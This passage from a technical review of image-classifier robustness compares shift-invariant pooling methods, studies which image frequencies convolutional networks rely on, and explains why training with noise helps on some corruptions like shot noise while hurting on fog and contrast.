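|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.29% → 73.31% | 89.79% → 97.70% | 75.18% → 82.63% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.47% → 78.10% | 94.35% → 98.28% | 85.65% → 86.20% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.33% → 67.77% | 85.37% → 97.91% | 65.25% → 83.75% |
| DINOv2 | 84.11% → 82.66% | 93.45% → 98.68% | 84.16% → 89.88% |

With the Mexican hat filter, DINOv2's accuracy was 82.43%. The filter improved the stability of the model's internal representation more than that of its labels. The share of images for which the retrieved photograph stayed the same under the worst one-pixel shift rose from 62% to 95%.

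DINOv2 lost about 1.5 points of accuracy, and the two ConvNeXt models lost around five. Shifman and Weiss call the loss negligible, which is fair only for DINOv2. Accuracy falls because a crop of 140 by 140 pixels covers only 39% of the usual input. A larger crop would preserve more accuracy but weaken the guarantee. For example, Shifman and Weiss would expect no loss of accuracy with crops of 224 by 224 pixels from a picture of 256 by 256, but the formula would then guarantee stability under one-pixel shifts for only 78% of images.

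The method can also handle cyclic shifts if it includes crops that wrap around the edges. A cyclic shift leaves this set of crops unchanged, so the guarantee becomes exact for shifts by whole pixels. With these crops, DINOv2 reached 83.93% accuracy on the full validation set, compared with 84.1% without the method.

Even the realistic version requires the pixels in the winning crop to be exactly the same after the shift. They are when a program moves a window over a stored picture, but two frames from a real camera also differ by sensor noise and by fractions of a pixel. Shifman and Weiss say their method handles only whole-pixel shifts. The score that uses random weights followed by a remainder is probably more fragile here, since a tiny change in brightness can alter it completely. The Mexican hat score changes gradually and should be more stable, but neither is guaranteed to work in this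 case.

### Proposals from 2026

Singh and colleagues propose another replacement for pooling, called Gaussian-Hermite sampling. The layer finds the largest value in its feature maps and shifts the maps cyclically to put that value at a fixed position. It then describes each map as a weighted sum of smooth, wave-like patterns, the Gaussian-Hermite polynomials, and redraws it from these patterns on a smaller grid. A cyclic shift moves the whole map, including its largest value, so the centred maps don't change. The proof relies only on this centring and would work with any other fixed set of patterns. The polynomials add a form of blurring.

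The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column is the time the pooling step took in a separate test on small images.

| Pooling method | Shift consistency | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-pooling | 90.9% | 92.0% | 0.27 ms |
| Blur before subsampling | 98.1% | 94.3% | 0.41 ms |
| APS with blur | 100% | 94.5% | 2.56 ms |
| Gaussian-Hermite sampling | 100% | 95.5% | 2.71 ms |

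The new method is as consistent as APS and needs a similar amount of computation, about ten times as much as max-pooling. Its advantage in accuracy is less certain, because Singh and colleagues also report 95.0% for what appears to be the same network and test, which would halve the lead over APS. On three other ResNets, the two methods differed by at most about 0.3 points.

They also compared the pooling layers directly by shifting a test image and measuring how much each layer's output changed. The output changed by 0.48 for APS and by zero for their own method. This comparison puts APS at a disadvantage because its output is meant to shift with the image, and global pooling later removes that shift.

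Singh and colleagues did not test their layer on ImageNet or with half-pixel or realistic shifts, and their proof covers only cyclic shifts by whole pixels. Realistic shifts could be a particular problem because the layer centres the whole map on a different point if the largest value leaves the frame or a larger one enters. APS bases its choice on the energy of an entire grid, so a few new pixels are less likely to change that choice.

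Alabau-Bosque and colleagues made a much simpler change to VGG16, also in 2026. They kept its trained convolutional layers. Besides the version described earlier, which pools only the last feature maps, they tested one that also pools the maps after each earlier max-pooling layer and passes all the averages to the final classifier. In the same ImageNet test, with shifts of up to 50 pixels, the results were:

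| Version | Average accuracy | Average loss from shifting | Weights to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard layers | 64.0% | 9 points | 5.2 million |
| Pooling at the end | 66.4% | 6 points | 82,000 |
| Pooling at several depths | 63.6% | 5 points | 236,000 |

The abstract reports the best figures from two versions of the network, 66.4% accuracy from one and a loss of five points from the other. Both versions lost less accuracy under shifts than the standard network did and had far fewer weights to train.

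These figures measure accuracy, not how often a prediction changes, so they can't be compared with the consistency figures for the other methods. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues shifted each image by tiling copies of it and moving a window over the tiles. This is equivalent to a cyclic shift, so realistic shifts were not tested here either. The network also keeps its strides, and the version with pooling at several depths still showed a periodic pattern of errors on handwritten digits. Their change reduces the effect of an object's overall position, but it does not guarantee stable predictions under a one-pixel shift.

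## Which image frequencies do networks rely on?

Blur layers and alias-free designs control which frequencies survive subsampling, but this does not show which frequencies a network relies on to recognise an object. "Relies on" can mean three things: a band of frequencies carries information that identifies the object, a trained network uses that band, or the network's output is sensitive to changes in it.

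A small example shows how these can differ. Suppose every picture of a cat contains a slow wave of strength *a* = 1 and a fast wave of strength *b* = 0.1. Every picture of a dog contains the same waves upside down, so *a* = −1 and *b* = −0.1. A classifier computes the score

$$s = a + 5b$$

and answers "cat" if the score is positive. A cat's score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

| Question | Method | Answer in the example |
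|---|---|---|
| Which frequencies carry usable information? | Train and test networks on filtered images | Both, because either wave alone identifies the animal |
| Which frequencies does a trained network use? | Filter or mask the images given to a trained network | Mainly the slow wave, which supplies 1 of the 1.5 points |
| To which frequencies is it sensitive? | Add waves to the image, or take the Fourier transform of the gradient | Mainly the fast wave: lowering *b* by 0.4 turns the cat into a dog (*s* = −0.5), while lowering *a* by 0.4 does not (*s* = 1.1) |

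As in this example, the fast waves in photographs are weak. A network that uses weak waves has to amplify them, which also makes it sensitive to any disturbance at those frequencies.

### Information in filtered images

Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered photographs. After severe low-pass filtering, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but the networks still classified more than 30% of them correctly, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. After severe high-pass filtering, accuracy was about 50%, although the images were so faint that the researchers had to rescale the pixel values to make anything visible. Low and high frequencies therefore both carry a lot of information about an image's category.

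Yin and colleagues put a less severe low-pass filter in front of a ResNet-50. It kept only a square of 45 by 45 frequency components, about 4% of those in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The network still reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for the ordinary version, so most fine detail is redundant for this task.

*High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019) seems to contradict the finding about high frequencies. The researchers trained one ResNet-18 on the 49 lowest-frequency components of each CIFAR-10 image and another on the rest. The first reached 61.7% accuracy on the test set and the second only 20.0%. When they removed more of the low frequencies from the training images, accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance level.

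The difference lies in the test images, which Yin and colleagues filtered in the same way as the training images and Wang, Wu and colleagues left unfiltered. In the unfiltered test, a network trained only on high frequencies received strong low frequencies that were absent from its training images. Its failure means that what a network learns from high frequencies alone does not carry over to complete images, not that high frequencies lack information. Much of what a network learns from low frequencies does carry over.

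A network's ability to use information also depends on the form of its input. In *When frequency domain classification is superior to spatial*, Harel, Rosner and colleagues (2026) trained a VGG network on images from 100 ImageNet categories, then trained the same architecture on the images' Fourier coefficients. The coefficients contain the same information as the pixels, but accuracy was 79.4% with pixels and 50.6% with coefficients. Harel and colleagues attribute the gap to the lack of local features in the frequency domain, since convolutional filters detect patterns among neighbouring values. On a collection of material textures, which look much the same all over, accuracy was higher with coefficients (69.6%) than with pixels (61.2%).

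### Testing trained networks on filtered images

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, tested whether networks learn what objects look like or only statistical regularities in the dataset. They made two altered versions of CIFAR-10. In one, they kept only the lowest 37% or so of the frequency components. In the other, they removed a random 10% of the components, the same ones in every image. Judging from examples, they thought people could still easily recognise the objects. They then trained a 200-layer network on each version and tested it on all of them. The table shows the error rates.

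| Training images | Unfiltered test images | Low-pass test images | Randomly filtered test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The error rate of the network trained on low-pass images was only about one percentage point higher on unfiltered images than the ordinary network's, so high frequencies were almost unnecessary for the task. But the ordinary network had come to depend on them, and removing them from the test images more than quadrupled its error rate. Greater depth barely helped, since a 92-layer network had an error rate of 25.8% in the same test. The effect was smaller on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where low-pass filtering raised the error rate from 1.9% to 8.3%.

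Jo and Bengio conclude that networks tend to learn surface regularities instead of abstract concepts. Their results show that networks depend on the frequency content of the training images, but support the broader conclusion less directly. Filtering removes detail but also adds faint ripples around edges, and a network may fail partly because the ripples are unfamiliar. Training on all three versions nearly closed the gap. Jo and Bengio consider this robustness superficial and limited to the filters used in training, but they did not test the network trained on all three versions with other filters.

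How much a network depends on fine detail varies greatly between datasets. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, removed the highest-frequency components, more than 90% of the total, from the images used to test two ResNet-50 networks. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 18.6% on CIFAR-10, but only from 84.6% to 77.2% on photographs from 25 ImageNet categories. CIFAR-10 images have so few pixels that even an animal's outline depends on high-frequency components.

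The small images still contained useful low frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained another ResNet-50 with a penalty on sensitivity to higher frequencies, and it correctly classified 78.3% of the same heavily filtered CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary network's 18.6% is therefore a poor measure of how much information the filter left.

A network's classification of an image can depend entirely on high frequencies. Wang, Wu and colleagues split CIFAR-10 images into low-frequency and high-frequency parts and gave each part to a trained ResNet-18. They present eight images that the network recognised from the high-frequency part, which is almost invisible to people, but not from the low-frequency part, which looks much like the original. They selected these eight to illustrate the effect, so the examples do not show how common it is.

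The same group got a better idea of the balance between low and high frequencies by testing RetinaNet, a network that locates and names the objects in a picture, on larger photographs. They measured its mean average precision, a score that accounts for both missed objects and false alarms. The score was 35.6% on complete images, 27.5% on the low frequencies alone and 10.7% on the high frequencies alone. RetinaNet used mainly low frequencies, though it lost some accuracy without the high ones. People and networks may both need fine detail, particularly for small objects.

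### What a network learns first

The order in which a network learns frequencies also suggests which ones it relies on. Wang, Wu and colleagues repeatedly tested their ResNet-18 on low-pass versions of the training images as it trained. After one pass through the data, it already recognised about 40% of the images from their 49 lowest-frequency components. It picked up the higher frequencies later. This preference disappeared when they shuffled the labels, so that the network could only memorise the images. They suggest that the network learns low frequencies first because people assigned the labels, and what people see in a picture lies mostly in its low frequencies.

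In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested whether the preference for low frequencies is a general rule. They generated small artificial images in four categories. One category contained waves from a single frequency band, and the others contained waves from several. In separate datasets, that single band was the lowest, the highest or one of the two in between. ResNet18 always learned the single-band category first, even when its band was the highest. The order of learning depended on how clearly a category's frequencies set it apart from the others.

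They found something similar in photographs from ten ImageNet categories, where ResNet18 learned zebras and hummingbirds early. Zebra pictures have unusually strong middle and high frequencies, and hummingbird pictures have unusually little energy at almost all frequencies.

### Frequency shortcuts and learned masks

A category that stands out in this way may lead a network to learn a frequency shortcut, where it recognises the category from a small set of frequencies and ignores the rest. To find such shortcuts, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues removed one frequency at a time from all images of a category and recorded how much the network's loss, its measure of error during training, increased. They then filtered the test images of all ten categories to keep only the 5% of frequencies whose removal had increased the loss most. They regard it as evidence of a shortcut if the network still recognises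 the category and also assigns many images from other categories to it.

| Network | Category | Recognised, full images | Recognised, 5% of frequencies | Other images given this label, 5% of frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Zebra | 96% | 80% | 12% |
| ResNet18 | Container ship | 94% | 54% | 19% |
| ResNet50 | Container ship | 94% | 70% | 23% |
| VGG16 | Container ship | 96% | 70% | 42% |
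| ResNet18, stylised training images | Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 55% |

The zebra result is fairly convincing, because the network recognised most zebras and mislabelled relatively few other images as zebras. It also labelled a person in zebra-patterned clothes as a zebra with high confidence. The Siamese cat result is weaker, because an image that has lost 95% of its frequencies looks unlike anything in the training set, and the network must still choose one of ten labels. If it usually labels strange images "Siamese cat", both percentages will be high even without a shortcut for cats.

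Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues also report that shortcuts transfer between architectures. They filtered the input of a vision transformer using the sets of frequencies found for the ResNet18 trained with stylised images. The transformer recognised 82% of the Siamese cats, which fits their claim. It also recognised 92% of the container ships, but that cannot be a transferred shortcut, because the ResNet18 had recognised only 6% of the ships from the same frequencies.

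Larger networks and data augmentation did not reliably remove shortcuts. With AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a training image, the share of zebras that ResNet18 recognised using its 5% of frequencies fell from 80% to 16%, but the share of container ships rose from 54% to 88%.

Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, let an optimisation program find the essential frequencies. They trained a VGG11 network on greyscale photographs from five ImageNet categories and then fixed its weights. Their mask *M* has one number for each frequency. The program multiplies the Fourier transform of an image *x* by the mask and transforms the result back into a filtered image *x̄*. It then adjusts the mask to solve

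$$\min_M \; \sum_{x} e^{\left[L(\bar{x}) - L(x)\right]^2} + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_1$$

where *L* is the network's loss. The first term grows when filtering changes the loss. The second term adds up the absolute values in the mask, so it pushes every unnecessary entry towards zero, and *λ* sets the balance between the two. The solution is a mask that keeps as little as possible while the network performs as before.

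Karantzas and colleagues computed a separate mask for each photograph, and each mask kept very few frequencies. People could not recognise the filtered pictures, which looked like abstract textures, but the network performed as well on them as on the originals. When the researchers instead removed only these few frequencies, people could still recognise the objects, but the network's performance dropped by about 45%.

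The first result alone would not prove that the network normally uses those frequencies. The program fits each mask to one image and its correct label, so it may find a combination that happens to produce the right answer. That explanation is less likely because the network does worse when those frequencies are removed. However, it still often gives the right answer without them, so "essential" is too strong a word.

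The masks also depended on how the network was trained. For these comparisons, Karantzas and colleagues computed one mask for the whole validation set. Training on randomly resized images moved the mask towards low frequencies, and training on randomly rotated images moved it towards high ones. Random shifts had a mixed effect.

### Adding single waves

Filtering takes frequencies away. To measure sensitivity, Yin and colleagues added them instead, one wave at a time. Let *U*ᵢⱼ be an image that contains only the wave with vertical frequency *i* and horizontal frequency *j*, scaled so that the squares of its pixel values add up to 1. The perturbed image and the resulting error rate are

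$$\tilde{X}_{ij} = X + r\,v\,U_{ij}, \qquad H(i,j) = \mathbb{E}_{X,r}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{f(\tilde{X}_{ij}) \neq y\}\Big]$$

where *v* is the strength of the perturbation, *r* is +1 or −1 at random, *y* is the correct label and *f* is the network. For colour images, they perturb each colour channel separately. The values *H*(*i*,*j*), drawn as a grid of coloured cells with the lowest frequency in the centre, form the Fourier heat map.

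For a row of four pixels, the fastest wave is *U* = (½,−½,½,−½). With *v* = 0.2, it makes the pixels alternately 0.1 brighter and 0.1 darker. Yin and colleagues used *v* = 4 on CIFAR-10, which changes pixels by about 12% of the brightness range (root mean square), and *v* = 15.7 on ImageNet, which changes them by about 7%.

On both datasets, the ordinarily trained network was highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. Some waves reduced accuracy on ImageNet to below 30%. At a strength of 24, or about 11% of the brightness range, some reduced it to below 10%, although people could still recognise the objects. Training with noise changes the heat map considerably.

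The waves in the map all have the same strength, whereas in a photograph the slow waves are usually stronger than the fast ones. Adding a slow wave therefore changes the slow waves already in the photograph only modestly, while a fast wave of the same strength may be many times stronger than any at that frequency in the training images. High sensitivity to fast waves therefore does not show that the network bases most of its decisions on them. The classifier in the cat-and-dog example reacts mainly to the fast wave but gets most of its score from the slow one.

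### The Fourier transform of the gradient

A heat map requires a separate test for every frequency, but Krishnamachari and colleagues obtain the sensitivity to all frequencies from a single calculation. They start with the input gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. From this, they calculate how much the loss would change if each wave became slightly stronger.

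The chain rule of calculus connects the two. An image *x* is the inverse Fourier transform of its list of waves, *x̂*. If the transform is scaled so that it preserves the sum of squares, then

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\hat{x} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \nabla_{\hat{x}} L = \mathcal{F}(\nabla_x L)$$

The Fourier transform of the pixel gradient is therefore the gradient with respect to the waves. Krishnamachari and colleagues call this the "basis trick" and prove that it works for any transform with this scaling property.

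Writing *G*(*u*,*v*) for the transformed gradient, they add up its power over all waves of about the same frequency *k*, whatever their direction, and divide by the total without the zero frequency:

$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} |G(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\geq 1} |G(u,v)|^2}$$

Here *r*(*u*,*v*) is the distance from the zero frequency, rounded to a whole number. They average the result over 1,000 images. For the cat-and-dog classifier, the gradient is 1 for the slow wave and 5 for the fast one, so the fast wave's share is 25/26, or 96%.

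The *P*ₖ are shares, so they don't measure how sensitive a network is overall compared with another. The sum also favours higher frequencies somewhat, because there are about twice as many waves at distance 20 as at distance 10. A gradient with equal power everywhere would therefore still produce a rising curve. The gradient describes only very small changes, whereas a heat map uses visible ones, but the two methods agreed when Krishnamachari and colleagues added single waves to test images. The CIFAR-10 network made most errors at medium and high frequencies, and the SVHN network at low to medium ones, as expected from their gradients.

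The gradient measure confirms that the frequencies a network relies on depend heavily on the dataset. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were most sensitive to high frequencies, and those trained on SVHN to low ones. ImageNet networks were sensitive to a wide range, with a peak in the middle. Training on strongly blurred, pixelated or noisy versions of CIFAR-10 made networks more sensitive to lower frequencies, where more of the usable information remained.

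Architecture also affected which frequencies networks were sensitive to, though less among the common convolutional networks. On ImageNet, InceptionV3 was more sensitive to low frequencies, while a vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high ones. Big Transfer, a convolutional network designed for large-scale pretraining, was sensitive across the whole spectrum, with a drop only at the high end. These measurements were published in 2023. Comparable ones for the large pretrained image models and vision-language models of 2025 and 2026 appear to be scarce, so it is uncertain whether the pattern holds for them.

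### Comparing networks with people

Researchers can test a person, whose gradient they cannot compute, by adding noise to a picture and recording when the person stops recognising it. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, gave the same test to 14 people and 76 trained networks. The people and networks had to sort ImageNet photographs into 16 broad categories such as bear, bicycle and oven. The photographs were grey, with contrast reduced to 20%, and contained noise from one of seven frequency bands, each one octave wide (its highest frequency was twice its lowest).

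For each band, Subramanian and colleagues measured how strong the noise had to be to reduce accuracy to 50%. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven results and called it the observer's channel. The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, about the same as earlier studies had found for recognising letters and detecting striped patterns. The network channels ranged from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The widest was almost six times as wide as the human channel and covered nearly the entire range tested, although the abstract describes the network channels as two to four times as wide. Noise much coarser or finer than the details people use can therefore make a network fail, even though it hardly disturbs a person.

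The human width of 1.00 is only approximate, since the bands were an octave apart and the noise had only four strengths. The low contrast may also have put the networks at a disadvantage. Unless the images were adjusted to the usual ImageNet brightness and contrast, only 20 of the 76 networks exceeded 50% accuracy, even without noise. Still, all 76 networks had a channel more than twice as wide as the human one, a difference too large for these problems to explain easily.

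Subramanian and colleagues treat the channel as the range of frequencies that an observer uses, although adding noise strictly measures sensitivity rather than use. They acknowledge that filtering the image, which tests use more directly, gives different results in people.

They also suggested that networks with narrower channels might be more robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) tested this by training convolutional networks with a bias towards the human channel. These networks were markedly less robust to adversarial perturbations than ordinary ones. A bias towards very low frequencies, below 3.5 cycles per image, made networks modestly more robust, but networks with both biases were again less robust than ordinary ones.

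### Texture and shape

Unlike people, many convolutional networks also rely more on texture than on shape. Geirhos and colleagues showed this in 2019 with pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The shape bias, which is the share of such pictures that an observer classifies by outline, is 99% for people. Most of the networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested scored between 10% and 20%, though vision transformers and some very large convolutional networks scored higher.

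Several results suggest a link between texture and high frequencies, and between shape and low ones. In the comparison of 76 networks, those with narrower channels had a stronger shape bias. Channel width explained 29% of the variation between networks, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together explained 51%. Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet, in which each photograph has the texture of a painting, so that texture no longer reveals the category. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that training on it makes networks more sensitive to lower frequencies.

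The distinction between texture and shape is not the same as the one between high and low frequencies. A zebra's stripes are a texture, but in a close-up they have fairly low frequencies, and the sharp outline of a shape contains every frequency. The shortcuts that Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues found could be textures, shapes or colours, depending on what set a category apart in the training images.

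Krishnamachari and colleagues tested the connection more directly by cutting CIFAR-10 images into four squares and shuffling the squares, which destroys the overall shape but preserves most of the texture. The ordinary ResNet-50 still classified 66.5% of the shuffled images correctly. A network trained to be sensitive mainly to low frequencies classified only 43.2% correctly, which suggests that it depended more on overall shape. However, a network trained to be about equally sensitive to all frequencies classified only 46.8% correctly, so a network can depend on overall shape without being limited to low frequencies.

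## Why does training with noise help on some corruptions and hurt on others?

Gaussian augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images, makes a network much better at recognising noisy pictures but worse at recognising foggy ones. Yin and colleagues measured both effects on CIFAR-10-C. They trained one network in the ordinary way, one with Gaussian augmentation and one with adversarial training. For the augmentation, they added noise to every pixel of every image, drawing a new noise level between 0 and 10% of the brightness range at each training step.

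The table shows the accuracy of the three networks, averaged over the five levels of severity. Shot noise imitates the grain of photographs taken in poor light.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian augmentation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 85.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
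| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 80.5% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% |

On average, Gaussian augmentation raised accuracy by more than five percentage points. The mean corruption error (mCE), for which Yin and colleagues used their ordinary network as the baseline instead of AlexNet, fell only from 100% to 98%. The two measures differ because the mCE averages ratios of errors, which gives more weight to new errors on corruptions where the ordinary network made few. Noise training cut the error on shot noise from 32% to 8%, a ratio of 0.24, but raised the error on fog from 10% to 28%, a ratio of 2.8. If these were the only two corruptions, average accuracy would rise by about three points, but the mCE would be 152%.

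*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) had reported the trade-off earlier. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary network was 85.7% accurate and an adversarially trained one was 55.3% accurate. These figures come from one severity level in a separate experiment, so they can't be compared with the averages above. On ImageNet, Gaussian augmentation raised an InceptionV3 network's accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered its accuracy on fog from 60.0% to 54.0%.

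Most of the ImageNet gain on noise disappeared when Ford and colleagues used the published ImageNet-C files, which store the corrupted pictures as compressed JPEGs. Accuracy on Gaussian noise in these files rose only from 36.6% to 40.3%. The network had trained on uncompressed noise, and compression changes the noise in ways that people can hardly see. Yin and colleagues avoided this problem by corrupting the ImageNet pictures in memory.

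### How noise could turn a network towards low frequencies

Yin and colleagues propose that whether training with noise helps depends on which frequencies a corruption changes. In their explanation, training with noise makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones, so it copes better with damage to high frequencies and worse with damage to low ones.

The cat-and-dog classifier from the previous section shows how this could happen. Its rule was *a* + 5*b*, where *a* measures a slow wave (*a* = 1 in cats) and *b* measures a fast one (*b* = 0.1). Suppose training adds equally strong random noise to both waves. The noise easily hides the fast wave, which makes that wave a poor guide to the animal. The rule that makes the fewest errors then weights each wave in proportion to its strength, which gives *a* + 0.1*b*.

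| Cat picture | Original rule, *a* + 5*b* | Rule after noise training, *a* + 0.1*b* |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1.5 (cat) | 1.01 (cat) |
| Fast wave lowered by 0.4 | −0.5 (dog) | 0.97 (cat) |
| Slow wave lowered by 1.2 | 0.3 (cat) | −0.19 (dog) |

The new rule withstands damage to the fast wave but fails when the slow wave changes sign, because it no longer uses the fast wave.

### Measuring the frequencies in a corruption

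Yin and colleagues measure which frequencies a corruption *C* changes by subtracting the original image *X* from the corrupted one and taking the Fourier transform of the difference, *C*(*X*) − *X*. For random noise, the difference is the noise itself, which has equal energy at all frequencies. Blur barely changes low frequencies but weakens high ones, so the difference lies mostly at high frequencies.

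The contrast corruption is a low-frequency one because photographs are. YAMLE, a machine-learning software package, contains an adapted copy of the benchmark's code, in which the program moves every pixel towards the mean brightness *μ* of its colour channel:

$$C(X) = \mu + c\,(X-\mu), \qquad C(X)-X = -(1-c)(X-\mu)$$

For images of CIFAR-10's size, *c* falls from 0.75 at the mildest level to 0.15 at the most severe. The difference between the altered image and the original is a faint negative of the photograph, so it has the photograph's spectrum apart from the zero frequency, with most of its energy at low frequencies. Fog also has most of its energy there. The program generates it with the diamond-square algorithm, which starts from a coarse pattern and adds smaller and smaller random variations at finer and finer scales, so the result looks like soft clouds.

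A single number summarises how much of a corruption's energy lies at high frequencies:

$$\text{high-frequency share} = \frac{\lVert H(C(X)-X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X)-X\rVert^2}$$

*H* is a high-pass filter. For the 32-by-32-pixel images of CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues gave it a bandwidth of 27, so it keeps a square of 27 by 27 frequency components around the highest frequency. They averaged the share over all test images and severity levels. Three simple changes to an image show how it behaves:

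- Making every pixel brighter by the same amount changes only the zero frequency, which the filter removes. The share is 0.
- A faint checkerboard, which makes neighbouring pixels alternately brighter and darker in both directions, contains only the highest frequency. The share is 1.
- White noise has the same expected energy in each of the 32² = 1,024 components, and the filter keeps 27² = 729 of them. The share is about 0.71.

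The square used in this measure keeps only waves that complete at least three cycles both across and down the image. Fine vertical stripes vary quickly from left to right, but their share is 0, the same as for a uniform change in brightness, because they don't vary from top to bottom.

### Tests of the explanation

The first evidence came from Fourier heat maps, which chart a network's errors when a single wave is added to an image. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was robust only to the lowest-frequency waves. Networks trained with Gaussian augmentation or adversarial training were far more robust to higher frequencies but slightly less robust to the very lowest, a loss that Yin and colleagues call "subtle but distinct". Gaussian augmentation had a similar effect on ImageNet.

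Next, they tested the networks on CIFAR-10 images with added noise limited to one range of frequencies. They made this noise by filtering random noise and rescaling it so that it changed pixels by about 25% of the brightness range (root mean square). The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two when the noise contained only the nine lowest frequency components, but it did far worse than the other two when the noise contained only high frequencies.

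The networks in these two experiments trained with noise, which could change a network in many ways. Yin and colleagues therefore also imposed a frequency preference directly, by training networks with a fixed filter in front. The low-pass filter kept 4% of the frequency components in the ImageNet network from the previous section, and about 22% on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | CIFAR-10: no filter | Low-pass | High-pass | ImageNet: no filter | Low-pass | High-pass |
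|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 96.3% | 92.4% | 93.8% | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 74.5% | 53.7% | 42.9% | 48.9% | 38.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 87.7% | 47.4% | 41.9% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 81.9% | 88.1% | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 69.2% | 78.1% | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

Like networks trained with noise, the low-pass networks did better on noise and blur and worse on fog and contrast. The high-pass CIFAR-10 network lost accuracy on every corruption, though much less on fog than on noise. Yin and colleagues describe only this high-pass result in their discussion, but their ImageNet figures support their argument better, because the high-pass network gained about seven points on fog and five on contrast.

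The high-pass filter is surprisingly mild. Its bandwidth is 31 out of 32 on CIFAR-10 and 223 out of 224 on ImageNet, so by Yin and colleagues' definition it removes only waves that are constant in one of the two directions. This evens out the average brightness of the rows and of the columns. On ImageNet, the filter removes less than 1% of the components, but these include some of the broad light and shade that fog alters. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect for tasks in which texture identifies the category. Removing low-frequency components from slightly foggy images raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by up to 40%.

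A preference for low frequencies cannot explain the whole benefit of noise training. The ImageNet low-pass filter removes about 96% of the energy of white noise, but it raised accuracy on Gaussian noise only from 44.9% to 49.0%, while Gaussian augmentation raised it to 69.6%. Part of the gap may be due to useful detail that the filter removes, since the filtered network was also about five points less accurate on clean images. But a network trained with noise must also have learned to cope with noise at frequencies that the filter lets through.

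In the last test, Yin and colleagues plotted each network's difference in accuracy from the ordinary network against the high-frequency share of the 15 corruptions, then fitted a straight line for each network. The networks with Gaussian augmentation, adversarial training or a low-pass filter gained more accuracy on corruptions with a higher share, while the network with a high-pass filter lost more. These trends have exceptions. For example, Gaussian augmentation lowered accuracy on motion blur by 3.6 points, even though motion blur removes fine detail.

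A method that uses no noise leads to the same trade-off. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021) added a training penalty that keeps the first layer's feature maps smooth. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between horizontal and vertical neighbours. For example, the row (0,1,0,1) gives a penalty of 3, while (0,0,1,1) gives 1.

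On corrupted pictures from 100 ImageNet categories, networks with this penalty made fewer errors for all high-frequency corruptions, but more for brightness, contrast and fog. Their error on undamaged pictures rose from 11.8% to 14.8%. These networks could not have become used to noise, so the results are good evidence that suppressing high frequencies is part of the cause.

### How much of the loss is avoidable?

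Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, repeated the comparison with a smaller network, ResNet-18, and varied the strength of the training perturbations. The radius *ε* in the table is the largest perturbation allowed, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes to all pixel values, where brightness runs from 0 to 1.

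| CIFAR-10-C | No perturbation | *ε* = 0.01 | *ε* = 0.1 | *ε* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 78.4% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 44.0% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 73.7% |

Adversarial training with even the weakest perturbations lowered accuracy on fog and contrast, and stronger perturbations lowered it further. Accuracy on noise rose and then fell as the perturbations grew stronger. Training with the strongest perturbations in this table therefore gave lower average accuracy than no adversarial training, which may be why earlier studies disagreed about whether adversarial training helps against common corruptions.

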